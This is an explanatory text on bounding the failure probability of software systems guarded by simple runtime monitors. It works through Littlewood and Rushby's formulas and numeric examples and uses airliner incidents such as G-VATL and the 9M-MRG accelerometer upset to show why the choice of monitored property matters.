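If the main system fails on one demand in a thousand and its monitor has one chance in a hundred of being imperfect, the chance that the combined system fails on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

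The last step would not work for two merely reliable channels. If B fails on a demand, that is evidence that the demand is hard, so A is more likely to fail on it too. But B's imperfection is a property of its behaviour over all possible demands, so it is as true on an easy demand as on a hard one. Littlewood and Rushby suggest thinking of B as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process could have produced, with pB as the share of those programs that have a fault. The reactor's next demand is a separate draw.

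The pessimistic assumption makes this simplicity possible. The bound already treats a faulty B as useless, so it holds even if B's only fault affects exactly the demands on which A is likely to fail.

The derivation also assumes that the combining mechanism is negligible. Sizewell B comes close to this, since either system can act alone. "Failure" must mean a violation of the right safety requirements, which may differ from the ones the developers wrote down. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat a proof as evidence that pB is small. They do not define pB as the probability that B lacks a valid proof, because the specification behind a proof may be wrong.

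### What the assessors do not know

pA and pB are fixed numbers, but assessors have only beliefs about their values, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the reactor's safety requirements and so lose confidence in B, which is based on the same requirements. The average of pA × pB is then larger than the product of the two averages.

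Littlewood and Rushby put all such suspicions into one number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels. They again assume the worst. If there is a common fault, A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. If there is none, the assessors treat their remaining beliefs as independent and multiply their average estimates, PA and PB. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

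Littlewood and Rushby base their value for C on a British practice called a claim limit. Assessors in Britain commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, however good the evidence, because some doubt about the top-level requirements always remains. British guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for the common faults alone, but they use 10⁻⁵ because C also has to cover any remaining link between the assessors' beliefs about the two channels. If assessors set C too low, they could no longer justify treating the rest of those beliefs as independent.

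In their worked example, C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻². PA × PB is also 10⁻⁵, so the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby repeats the calculation with PB = 10⁻³ and gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives the bound for other values of PB, with C and PA unchanged.

| Probability that B is imperfect (PB) | Bound on the system's failure probability |
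|---|---|
| 1 (no credit for B) | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |

A modest case for B's perfection lowers the bound about fifty-fold. The last tenfold improvement in PB, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, lowers it by only 8 per cent, because improving B alone cannot bring the bound below C. Improving A cannot do so either. With PA and PB both at 10⁻⁴, their product is 10⁻⁸, and C makes up 99.9 per cent of the bound.

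Littlewood and Rushby are undecided about how to interpret this floor. It could be a warning against very strong claims in general, because they depend on assigning tiny probabilities to common-cause failures. Or it could be an artefact of their method, in which C combines the risk of a real common fault, which may be very small, with an allowance for how an assessor's beliefs depend on one another.

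### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, looked for a way to avoid using C. The assessor gives only a claim about each channel and a degree of doubt about each claim. For example, an assessor might be 95 per cent confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that pB is. If both claims are true, the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. However the beliefs are related, the chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the doubts, 5 + 10 = 15 per cent. The assessor can therefore be at least 85 per cent confident in that bound. Littlewood and Rushby, who use this example, give the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

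The figure of 10⁻⁸ is far lower than the bound with C, but the two measure different things. The 10⁻⁸ figure doesn't show how bad things are in the other 15 per cent of cases. Littlewood and Povyakalo also calculate an average failure probability, which has to include those cases, and the doubts about the two claims largely determine the result. With 95 per cent confidence that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and that pB is below 10⁻², the worst-case average is about 0.05, or one failure in twenty demands, because in the worst case there is a 5 per cent chance that both claims are false together and the system always fails.

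No real assessor believes a tested reactor protection system might fail every time. If the assessor is also certain that pA is below 10⁻³ and pB is below 10⁻¹, the average drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. (The paper gives 10⁻⁵, but its formula yields half that.) Most of the average still comes from the 5 per cent doubt, and the improvement depends entirely on the assessor being certain of those two limits.

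### From demands to flight hours

For a monitored system such as the drone, whose failures are counted per hour, the derivation carries over with little change. In any short interval, the operational system violates a safety requirement with some probability, and a monitor can miss the violation only if it is imperfect. Dividing by the length of the interval turns the probability into a rate. Littlewood and Rushby's bound on the rate of missed alarms is

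M1 + FA × PB1,

where FA is the failure rate of the operational system and PB1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss an alarm. M1 is the rate of missed alarms caused by anything the monitor and the operational system share, such as a sensor.

Only the monitor can raise a false alarm, so FA has no place in the second formula. The rate of false alarms is at most

M2 + FB2 × PB2.

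Here PB2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, FB2 is the rate at which it would raise them if it had one, and M2 is the contribution of shared parts. If c1 is the cost of a missed alarm and c2 the cost of a false one, the risk per hour is at most

c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2).

Take a drone with a monitor like Safeguard and some invented but reasonable values.

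| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| FA, rate at which the autopilot would take the drone out of its area | 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| PB1, probability of a fault that could cause missed alarms | 10⁻³ |
| M1, missed alarms from shared parts | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| FB2, false alarms if the monitor has a fault that causes them | 10⁻² per hour |
| PB2, probability of such a fault | 10⁻³ |
| M2, false alarms from shared parts | 10⁻⁶ per hour |
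| c1, cost of a missed alarm | $10 million |
| c2, cost of a false alarm (a lost drone) | $20,000 |

Missed alarms occur at most 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or once in five million hours. Without the monitor, the drone would leave its area once in 10,000 hours. False alarms occur at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 90,000 hours. Missed alarms cost up to $2.00 per flight hour and false alarms up to $0.22, compared with $1,000 per hour without the monitor.

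The formula leaves out the cost of correct alarms, which still bring the drone down. At 10⁻⁴ correct alarms per hour and $20,000 each, they add $2.00 per hour, as much as missed alarms cost.

If a false alarm were as dangerous as a missed alarm, with c2 also at $10 million, false alarms would cost $110 per hour and account for nearly all the risk. For such systems, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that PB2 might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise a false alarm. They consider a corresponding probability of 10⁻³ for missed alarms low enough to be very useful.

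The formulas for monitored architectures contain no C. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor which checks properties from the safety case is so different from the operational system that assessors can treat their beliefs about the two as independent. They also argue that careful design can make M1 and M2 small. This is more optimistic than their treatment of reactors, and the drone example shows why it may be too optimistic. Suppose the drone leaves its permitted airspace once in 100,000 flight hours because someone has given the autopilot and the monitor the same wrong polygon. Although the two share no sensor or code, this mistake adds 10⁻⁵ per hour to the failure rate, fifty times the missed-alarm rate just calculated. The sum therefore needs a term for such mistakes, whatever it is called, and that term can easily be the largest.

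### Where a figure of one in a thousand could come from

If a monitor's probability of imperfection is 10⁻³, about one in a thousand monitors built and checked in the same way would be imperfect, though nobody has a thousand such monitors to inspect. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a channel that has had thorough formal verification. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities and that they have little idea what values assessors would choose, so their own example uses the cautious end of the range.

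The experiments with many versions give a rough starting point for estimating PB: of the 48 AI-written programs that passed 200 tests, 21 failed at least once in the next million inputs. If the other 27 were perfect, a verification method would have to reject all but about one in 780 of the faulty programs to reduce the chance that an accepted program is imperfect to one in a thousand. Checking a position against a polygon is easier than evaluating fifteen geometric conditions, so a monitor should be more likely to be fault-free before verification. But CopilotVerifier's developers found eight bugs in a compiler that produced small, loop-free monitors. Nearly all the confidence therefore has to come from the proof, and gaps in the proof, such as an unverified compiler setting or a mistaken specification, limit how small PB can be.

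Testing can add to confidence that a monitor is fault-free. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use Bayesian methods in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* to model how failure-free operation should change the probability that a program is perfect. The effect depends on how often a faulty monitor would miss a violation. If it would miss one in a thousand, 4,600 tests without a failure reduce the odds that the monitor is faulty by a factor of a hundred. If it would miss one in a million, the same tests reduce the odds by only half a per cent.

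A fault that rare is also far less dangerous, but the bound doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if every imperfect monitor were useless. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues from the same group, covers a less absolute version in which the channel is only "quasi-perfect".

A single program's failure probability is the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by the probability that it fails if imperfect. Rushby says that assessors of nuclear protection systems in effect set the probability of imperfection to 1, so they need very expensive testing to bring the probability of failure if imperfect down to 10⁻⁴. If they accepted that verification had reduced the probability of imperfection to even one in ten, testing to 10⁻³ would support the same claim.

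The safety record of airliner software fits two different accounts. Rushby observed, in slides that predate the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, that software had caused no crash. The development process that the DO-178B guideline then prescribed for the most critical aircraft software may have brought the probability of imperfection below 10⁻⁹. But software had caused several incidents, so the true failure rate may be nearer 10⁻⁷. In that case the process might deliver a probability of imperfection of only 10⁻⁴, with the rest of the reliability coming from the manufacturers' extensive testing, for which they claim no credit. Rushby does not know which account is true, and they differ by a factor of 100,000 in the probability of imperfection, which an assessor would need to know.

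The formulas can show assessors which numbers they are relying on. Strigini (2025), who helped originate the idea of a probability of perfection, similarly argued in a workshop talk that writing out the probabilistic argument for a claim can reveal that the claim is outlandish. A more modest claim might hold up, usually once someone has found evidence that the original argument lacked. For a monitor, a claim of 10⁻² that an assessor can defend is more useful than an unsupported one of 10⁻⁴, and the reactor table shows that the difference between the two figures may matter little.

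### What aviation standards allow

Aviation standards give credit for monitors without asking anyone to estimate a probability of imperfection. They grade software by the harm its failure could do, from Level E to Level A, and require more verification at each step. In DO-178B, by Rushby's count, Level C had 57 verification objectives and Level A had 66. Rushby pairs Level C with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and Level A with 10⁻⁹. These rates are targets that go with the levels, and nobody has measured them for a particular program. (DO-178C has since replaced DO-178B.)

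In a 2006 position paper, certification specialists from the Americas and Europe doubted that a strict development process alone was enough for the most critical functions, and recommended adding fault tolerance. The aircraft industry's guidelines for system development, ARP4754, already offered a way to do this. Littlewood and Rushby report that the 1996 edition suggested a Level C operational channel with a Level A monitor could serve as a Level A system. The complex operational channel then needs less verification, because only the small monitor has to meet the strictest level. SAE, which publishes the guidelines, revised them in 2010 and 2023.

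Littlewood and Rushby offer their analysis as a formal basis for such rules. Suppose the Level C channel fails at its nominal rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the whole system has to stay below 10⁻⁹. Their formula multiplies the channel's failure rate by the monitor's probability of imperfection, so a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A probability that low is close to the range Littlewood and Rushby find credible. This leaves another 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for M1, the failures that defeat the channel and the monitor together. Testing cannot establish so low a rate, so the design has to be used to show that the channel and the monitor have almost nothing in common.

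ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened in 2021, applies the same division of labour to functions too complex to certify conventionally, including learned ones. As in Sha's Simplex, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function when the monitor detects a violation. Littlewood and Rushby model the system only up to the alarm and leave recovery mechanisms to later work. In the simplest extension of their formulas, PB1 would become the probability that the monitor, the switch or the recovery function has a fault. If each has a one in a thousand chance of a fault, the total could be as high as three in a thousand, which would triple the product FA × PB1.

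## The case that the choice of property matters more than the monitor's code

The calculations so far assume that the monitored property is well chosen. A monitor's probability of imperfection concerns only whether it will catch violations of the property its designers chose. If that property is a poor sign of danger, even a perfect monitor can give no warning as an aircraft gets into trouble. Littlewood and Rushby, who argue for simple monitors, also warn that "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". They see little point in demanding a high probability of perfection from a monitor with bad properties.

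In 2008, Rushby illustrated the problem with three incidents on airliners whose software was certified. The official investigations support much of the argument, but they show that incorrect code and shared equipment played a larger part than Rushby's short accounts suggest.

### An airliner with its fuel in the wrong tanks

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 registered G-VATL was flying from Hong Kong to London when one of its four engines lost power over the Netherlands. A few minutes later, a second engine began to fail. The aircraft still carried enough fuel to reach London, but not in the tanks that fed those engines.

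Each engine on this type draws from its own inner wing tank, and two computers, a master and a standby, keep the inner tanks topped up from the others. According to the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007), the transfers stopped at 19:34, almost eight hours before the first engine failed. The master computer had most probably lost the outputs that operate the pumps and valves and those that carry warnings to the cockpit. It did not hand over to the standby, perhaps because earlier faults had left the standby with a lower health rating. The investigators did not find out why the outputs failed, and both computers later passed their bench tests.

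The crew should have received a series of warnings as the first engine's tank emptied. The time for the backup signal assumes that the engine kept burning about 2,000 kg of fuel an hour.

| Time (UTC) | Fuel in the tank | Warning due | Time before the engine failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | Centre tank is not refilling the inner tank | 7 h 47 min |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | Trim tank is not transferring its fuel | 2 h |
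| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | Outer tanks are not transferring their fuel | 1 h |
| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel | 30 min |
| 03:03 to 03:07 | 840 to 704 kg | Low fuel (backup signal) | 21 to 25 min |

None of the warnings reached the pilots. The first four had to come from the master fuel computer. The backup signal came from a separate unit, but the designers had programmed the flight warning computer to ignore that unit unless both fuel computers had failed. The standby fuel computer was still sending data, so the signal was ignored. The pilots had opened the fuel display six times during the night, for about 12 seconds at most. No fuel had leaked, so the totals looked right, and no procedure required the pilots to check how the fuel was distributed. When the second engine faltered, they opened valves that let the engines share tanks. The engine recovered, and they landed at Amsterdam on three engines.

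Littlewood and Rushby blame the property that the backup unit monitored. A low level in an engine's tank is a poor indicator of a malfunctioning fuel system because it appears late. They would have monitored the distribution of fuel among the tanks, which goes wrong much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. According to the investigators' times, a check on distribution could have given the crew nearly eight hours instead of less than half an hour.

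However, the aircraft already had such a check. The warning due at 19:41 was about fuel distribution, and it failed because it had to come from the computer that had broken down. G-VATL's independent monitor checked a poorer property.

The AAIB therefore focused on independence. It concluded that if the backup signal had always been able to trigger the low-fuel warning, the crew would have seen the warning and moved the fuel by hand. It also noted that European rules required an independent low-fuel warning on small aircraft and helicopters but not on large airliners. *Airworthiness Directive* (2006), from the European regulator EASA, covered modifications to both the fuel control system and the flight warning computer.

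Littlewood and Rushby guess that the designers made the warning computer ignore the backup to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the fuel level more accurately. If so, the backup lost its independence because the property was weak. The official report does not give the designers' reason.

A programming error also contributed. Each fuel computer had a separate checking processor that should have shut off the master's outputs when the expected low-fuel warning did not go out, but the error had removed that ability from the software version then in use. With correct code, the standby should have taken over about half an hour before the engine failed, even though the property being checked was only a low fuel level.

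### From a claim about the aircraft to a number

A monitor cannot check a claim such as "the fuel system is safe", so engineers have to turn it into a comparison between sensor readings and a threshold. For the A340, the steps might look like this.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The fuel system causes a catastrophic loss of engine power no more than once in a billion flight hours |
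| Hazard | Engines run dry while other tanks still hold fuel |
| Property | As long as the centre tank holds fuel, each inner tank stays at its normal level |
| Predicate | For the first engine: fuel in its inner tank ≥ 17,200 kg, or the centre tank is empty |
| Threshold | Alarm if the inner tank is more than 500 kg below that level for 60 seconds while the centre tank still holds fuel |

The computers normally begin a transfer to that tank at 17,200 kg. The 500 kg margin is an invented value that allows for measurement errors and the time a valve takes to open. The existing low-fuel warning similarly uses a 60-second delay so that a brief disturbance in the readings does not set it off.

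At 2,000 kg an hour, the 500 kg margin delays the alarm by 15 minutes. On G-VATL the crew would still have had seven and a half hours. Lowering the threshold of the low-fuel warning by the same amount would have used up half of its 30 minutes. When a property is violated early, designers can set a threshold that avoids false alarms and lose little of the warning time.

Mistakes can enter at any step, and a proof about the monitor's code covers only what comes after the last step. The predicate depends on fuel probes, temperature sensors and a device that measures the fuel's density. The property also leaves out part of the hazard. If an inner tank leaked slowly, the centre tank would keep refilling it, and the predicate would stay true until the centre tank was empty. To catch a leak, the designers would need a second property, such as that the fuel on board plus the fuel burned equals the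 fuel loaded.

### Why component requirements are the wrong source

Rushby advises against taking a monitor's properties from the written requirements of the software it monitors. Developers of flight-critical software already test their code thoroughly against those requirements, so the code rarely violates them. When something goes wrong, the fault is often in the requirements. The flight warning computer on G-VATL did what its designers had specified when it ignored the backup signal, so a monitor that checked it against its specification would have detected no violation.

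Bloomfield and Rushby note that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among parts that each work correctly, so larger problems may not be visible in any single component.

Littlewood and Rushby would take the properties a monitor checks from the claims and assumptions in the system's safety case. Requirements usually describe tasks, such as opening a valve at a certain level, while a safety case describes conditions that must stay true, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel. Someone who misunderstood the task might still state the condition correctly, so the monitor is less likely to repeat the mistake.

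Aviation certification doesn't give engineers a list of such conditions. Rushby cites critics who found that the DO-178B guideline concerned the software's correctness and gave little indication of how the evidence related to the hazards of the whole aircraft. But aircraft makers do analyse hazards and possible failures for the whole system, and Rushby thinks modest changes to this analysis would produce explicit claims that a monitor could check.

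A safety case can contain hundreds of claims, so engineers need a way to choose which ones to monitor. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) proposes asking, before the system enters service, what could happen in operation to defeat each element of the safety case. For each such event, engineers decide what to observe, how to judge the observations and what value should trigger a response.

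Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with the object-detection component of a self-driving vehicle. One claim is that the component meets its safety requirement. Poor performance on the road would defeat this claim, so the monitor counts the objects that the whole fleet fails to detect in a set period. Another claim is that the test vehicle represents the vehicles in service. A later change to the vehicles would defeat this claim, so someone has to check the change reports. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count such procedures as monitors too, so their term covers more than components that watch a running system.

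The method gives engineers a reason for each monitor and shows which claims have no monitor. However, engineers can list only the events they foresee. Missed objects are also hard to count, because when a car fails to detect a cyclist, its own detections don't show the miss. Someone has to find it by other means, such as a second sensor or a later review of recordings.

### Assumptions, anomalies and safety properties

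Rushby describes three things a monitor can check: the assumptions behind the safety argument, departures from behaviour seen in testing, and the safety properties themselves.

Rushby would write a safety argument as a theorem of the form

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*,

which means that the requirement *R* follows from the design *S* together with the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. Writing the argument this way forces the engineers to state what they are taking for granted, and a monitor can then check some of it. Suppose that a drone's safety argument assumes winds of no more than 60 kilometres per hour. A monitor with a wind sensor would raise an alarm at 61. This wouldn't show that the drone was in danger, because it might be flying in the middle of its area with plenty of room. It would show that the argument no longer guaranteed its safety.

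Checks for anomalies need no explicit assumption. Engineers record how the program behaves during testing, and the monitor raises an alarm when behaviour in service differs. The record might list relationships that always held between variables, or which steps in the program directly followed which. If step C always directly followed step B in testing but directly follows step A in flight, the monitor reports an anomaly.

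The technique comes from computer security, where monitors look for programs that a virus has altered. Security engineers can derive the normal behaviour from the program's code, because the virus arrives later. Rushby points out that this would not work for a design fault, which is already in the code and would become part of the "normal" behaviour. The record of normal behaviour has to come from tests instead, in which developers would have noticed and repaired any faulty behaviour. An alarm then means either that something is wrong or that the testers never tried this situation. Rushby suggests logging the event for later investigation if the second explanation is more likely.

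| What the monitor checks | What an alarm shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption | The safety argument does not cover the present situation | Whether the system is in danger |
| Behaviour seen in testing | The system is doing something it did not do in the tests | Whether this is a fault or an untested but harmless case |
| A safety property | The system has violated a condition that its safety case requires | Which component caused the violation |

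Rushby expects assumptions and anomalies to give early warning, and safety properties to give a more definite sign of trouble. This is only a tendency, since fuel distribution is a safety property and on G-VATL it went wrong hours before any harm. How early an alarm comes depends on how far the monitored condition is from the accident.

### The accelerometer that came back

Some assumptions are hard to check in service. Rushby gives the example of a Boeing 777, registered 9M-MRG, that was climbing out of Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005 when its displays showed it approaching its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The crew disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth.

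The cause was false acceleration data from a unit with six accelerometers. In Rushby's account, the unit restarted when two accelerometers were faulty, although its restart procedure assumed at most one would be. Rushby argues that no monitor could have checked this assumption directly, because it is not always possible to tell which components are faulty.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes a different sequence in *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007). The unit's fifth accelerometer failed in June 2001. The unit detected the failure, stopped using the accelerometer and recorded the fault. But because of a software error, it no longer treated the accelerometer as faulty after the power was switched off and on again. When the sixth accelerometer failed in 2005, the software excluded it and started using the fifth again, with its large false readings,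 and the upset began about a second later.

The general assumption that every accelerometer in use is healthy was hard to check. It would not have been hard to check a narrower one, that no accelerometer with a recorded permanent failure was available for use. The record of the 2001 failure was still in the maintenance computer's memory, but the unit's start-up routine did not read it. The narrower check could have raised an alarm at every start-up for four years.

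An anomaly monitor might also have caught the problem. None of the manufacturers' certification tests had reproduced this sequence of failures, so the unit's behaviour would probably have registered as abnormal. But the alarm would have come when the fifth accelerometer returned, a second before the upset.

The flight control computer did make the initial pitching less severe, by comparing the unit's accelerations with those from a backup unit and limiting the difference. Boeing had kept this comparison even though the manufacturers' early analysis had indicated that the outputs it guarded against could not occur.

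The incident also weakens the claim that code matters less than properties, because the software that failed was itself a kind of monitor, meant to detect and exclude faulty sensors. Trying to prove that the code never readmits a permanently failed accelerometer would have exposed the error. But someone would first have had to think of that property, and the testers, who worked from the original requirements, had not. The property also needed careful wording, because later versions of the software deliberately readmitted sensors after a temporary fault.

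### Giving "eventually" a deadline

On G-VATL, fuel transfer had stopped. This was a liveness failure, which a monitor can detect only if the requirement sets a deadline. Without a deadline, eight hours with no transfer would not have violated the requirement, because the pumps might still have started in the ninth.

Rushby's rule that the pumps must run at least once an hour means that, for every time *t*, the pumps run at some point between *t* and *t* + 60 minutes. A monitor can check this with a timer that restarts whenever the pumps run and raises an alarm when it reaches 60 minutes.

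A one-hour deadline would have been reasonable on G-VATL. The computers normally kept the first engine's tank between 17,200 and 18,200 kg, and the engine burned that 1,000 kg in about half an hour. Counting from 19:34, the alarm would have come at 20:34, nearly seven hours before the engine failed. The rule would have to apply only while there was fuel left to transfer. The monitor would also have to check the pumps or the fuel itself, because the fuel computers kept calculating the right commands, and a monitor that checked only those calculations would not have raised an alarm.

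The new property is stricter than the old one. Pumps that start after 61 minutes violate it, even if no engine is close to running dry. The designers have replaced a requirement that no monitor could check with one that depends on a number, which they must justify.

Many requirements don't need a deadline. A system that does the wrong thing, or does something nobody asked for, already violates a safety property. Only requirements against loss of function, in which the system fails to act, need one.

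### Safety performance indicators

The same checks can also test a safety case's claims over time. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car whose safety case claims that it will not hit pedestrians. A supporting claim might be that the car stays at least a metre away from them. If it passes someone at 80 centimetres, nobody is hurt and there may be no reason to brake, but the supporting claim has proved false.

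Engineers call a runtime check on such a lesser claim a safety performance indicator. Each indicator has a threshold, a rate of violations above which they should doubt the claim. If one car violates the one-metre buffer far more often than others of the same model, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does so, the design or the safety case is probably wrong. These are leading indicators, because they give warning of possible future problems. Lagging indicators, such as a count of collisions, measure past safety. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, has extensive requirements for both.

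Leading indicators help when failures are so rare that they take too long to observe. At a rate of one collision in a hundred million hours, a fleet that drives a million hours a year would take about a century to produce one. If the same cars violated the buffer once in a thousand hours, the engineers would have about a thousand violations to study in the first year. They couldn't calculate the collision rate from these unless they knew how often a violation leads to a collision.

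An indicator is also useless if nobody has to act on it. The faulty unit on 9M-MRG had been recording an internal failure message, which the maintenance computer logged continually from the end of May 2005. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, trace this to the unit's fault-tolerant design. The unit could keep working on its reserves after a component failed, so operators could put off repairs, and the crew saw no message until a second failure. Boeing told the investigators that operators decided whether to remove a unit with such a message on economic rather than safety grounds.

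### When the property is a poor sign of the event

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) describes an emergency on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida, on 12 May 1997. The stall warning sounded and the aircraft rolled to extreme angles left and right. While the pilots were trying to recover, their main instrument displays went blank.

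A monitor had caused this. It was meant to detect faulty data, and it treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor wrongly registered a fault and triggered a reset, which blanked the displays. Littlewood and Rushby describe it as a reset of an avionics bus, the link that carries data between the aircraft's computers, but in an earlier letter the NTSB attributes it to the units that generate the displays.

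The monitor responded to high roll rates, as it was designed to, so Littlewood and Rushby call its action "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect". The weakness was in the property's fidelity, meaning how reliably a high roll rate indicates faulty data, the event the designers cared about.

Littlewood and Rushby exclude the property's fidelity from the monitor's probability of perfection, so a "perfect" monitor need not check a perfect property. Whether a program contains a critical fault is the same on every flight, but a property's fidelity varies from one occasion to the next. They therefore treat fidelity as a matter of reliability, like the failure rate of the operational system. It varies because a property is a model of something in the outside world, which works better in some situations than in others and depends on sensors that can fail.

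Suppose a fleet records 1,000 readings above 40 degrees per second, 990 from faulty data and ten from aircraft that really are rolling out of control. The property treats all of them as faulty, so it is right 99 per cent of the time but wrong in the ten cases when the pilots most need their instruments.

Fidelity affects missed alarms in the same way, and a small addition to the earlier formula shows by how much. Let φ be the probability that a dangerous event occurs without violating the monitored property. A monitor can miss the event because of a fault in the monitor or because the property does not register it, so the rate of missed alarms is at most

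M1 + FA × (PB1 + φ).

As before, M1 is the rate of missed alarms from shared parts, FA is the failure rate of the operational system, and PB1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The table uses the drone's values of 10⁻⁴ per hour for FA and 10⁻⁷ per hour for M1, with invented values for φ.

| PB1 | φ | Bound on missed alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.05 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
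| 10⁻³ | 0.005 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the property misses one dangerous event in twenty, making the monitor's code a hundred times less likely to be faulty lowers the bound by only 2 per cent, while making the property ten times better lowers it by 87 per cent. The advantage of improving the property would disappear for a monitor such as the drone's, if its property is very close to the dangerous event itself and φ is far below PB1.

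φ is also harder to estimate than PB1. Littlewood and Rushby could multiply FA by PB1 because a monitor's imperfection gives no information about whether the operational system will fail at a given moment. Fidelity offers no such simplification. φ has to be the proportion of misses among occasions when the operational system has already failed, and those may be just the strange conditions in which sensors and physical models are at their worst. An assessor who measured it in ordinary flying could be badly wrong. The link between failures that the idea of perfection was meant to remove comes back through the property.

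The remedy for low fidelity depends on whether a better property exists and on what the alarm triggers. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor of fuel distribution would work well, since a false alarm would only send the pilots to a troubleshooting procedure. For Flight 903, they doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor from the available data, and they conclude that the aircraft probably needed a different design. They suggest, among other things, adding checksums to the data. The sender calculates a number from each message and the receiver repeats the calculation, so a mismatch shows that the message changed on the way, even if its contents look plausible. The NTSB proposed the narrower remedy of modifying the display units' software and, in the meantime, better informing pilots that a screen could go blank.

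### Hazards that nobody listed

Engineers in the system-safety tradition go further and argue that, if accidents come from interactions among components that all work as specified, the hard part is finding the dangerous interactions. Bloomfield and Rushby count Three Mile Island, the loss of Air France Flight 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes among such accidents. They say that these failures often happen because designers drew the system's boundary around the machine and its immediate users, and left out the wider organisation and society. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis is a method for finding these wider hazards. One group applied it to a machine-learning system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

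This is a problem for the advice to take properties from the safety case. If the hazard analysis missed a hazard, the safety case contains no claim about it and the monitor won't check for it. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, and a monitor that checked only for collisions could have worked perfectly without flagging any of them.

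A wider analysis would add such hazards to the list, but some cannot be expressed as predicates. Goodloe's example is "do not behave erratically", a rule that any adult understands but that may be an open-ended problem to formalise. Even a property that engineers can state precisely may depend on data that the monitor cannot get, because the hardware is closed or the aircraft lacks the right sensor. In Goodloe's experience, this has often delayed projects and sometimes stopped them. At times engineers have had to rewrite the specification to mention only what the monitor could observe.

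## The case that simple monitors see too little and learned components must be trusted

On an ordinary street, a simple monitor usually lacks the data it needs. The drone monitor Safeguard needs only the drone's own position and motion, which satellite and inertial navigation supply. A monitor that keeps a car from hitting pedestrians needs the pedestrians' positions, which no conventional sensor measures. A camera produces an array of brightness values, and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, produces a cloud of points. The software that finds a person in either is usually a neural network.

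Some engineers conclude that the monitor must also use machine learning, or that developers must make the operational system itself trustworthy through training, testing and internal safeguards. Both approaches require trusting a learned component, which the monitor was supposed to make unnecessary.

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, considered giving a self-driving car's monitor its own simplified perception and decided that it would not work. They want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents accidents in a wide range of typical conditions). A monitor could be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening, but achieving both, they write, "seems inevitably to require a complex and potentially unverifiable perception component".

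Snow illustrates the limits of a simple monitor. Suppose a monitor brakes when more than a tenth of the lidar's points come from something close. It will miss a nearby motorcycle that accounts for fewer than a tenth of the points. If the threshold is lowered to catch the motorcycle, snowflakes will stop the car on an empty road. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles would solve the problem, but it is much harder to verify.

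Bloomfield and Rushby would rather put monitors around learned components than trust them, but they concede much of this case. They call the rival approach the "trustworthiness perspective" and say that systems such as self-driving cars need both approaches. One example of the rival approach is AMLAS, a six-stage method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021 for building a safety argument about a learned component. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) describes AMLAS as a way to gather the evidence while developers build the component.

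### How far testing can carry a learned component

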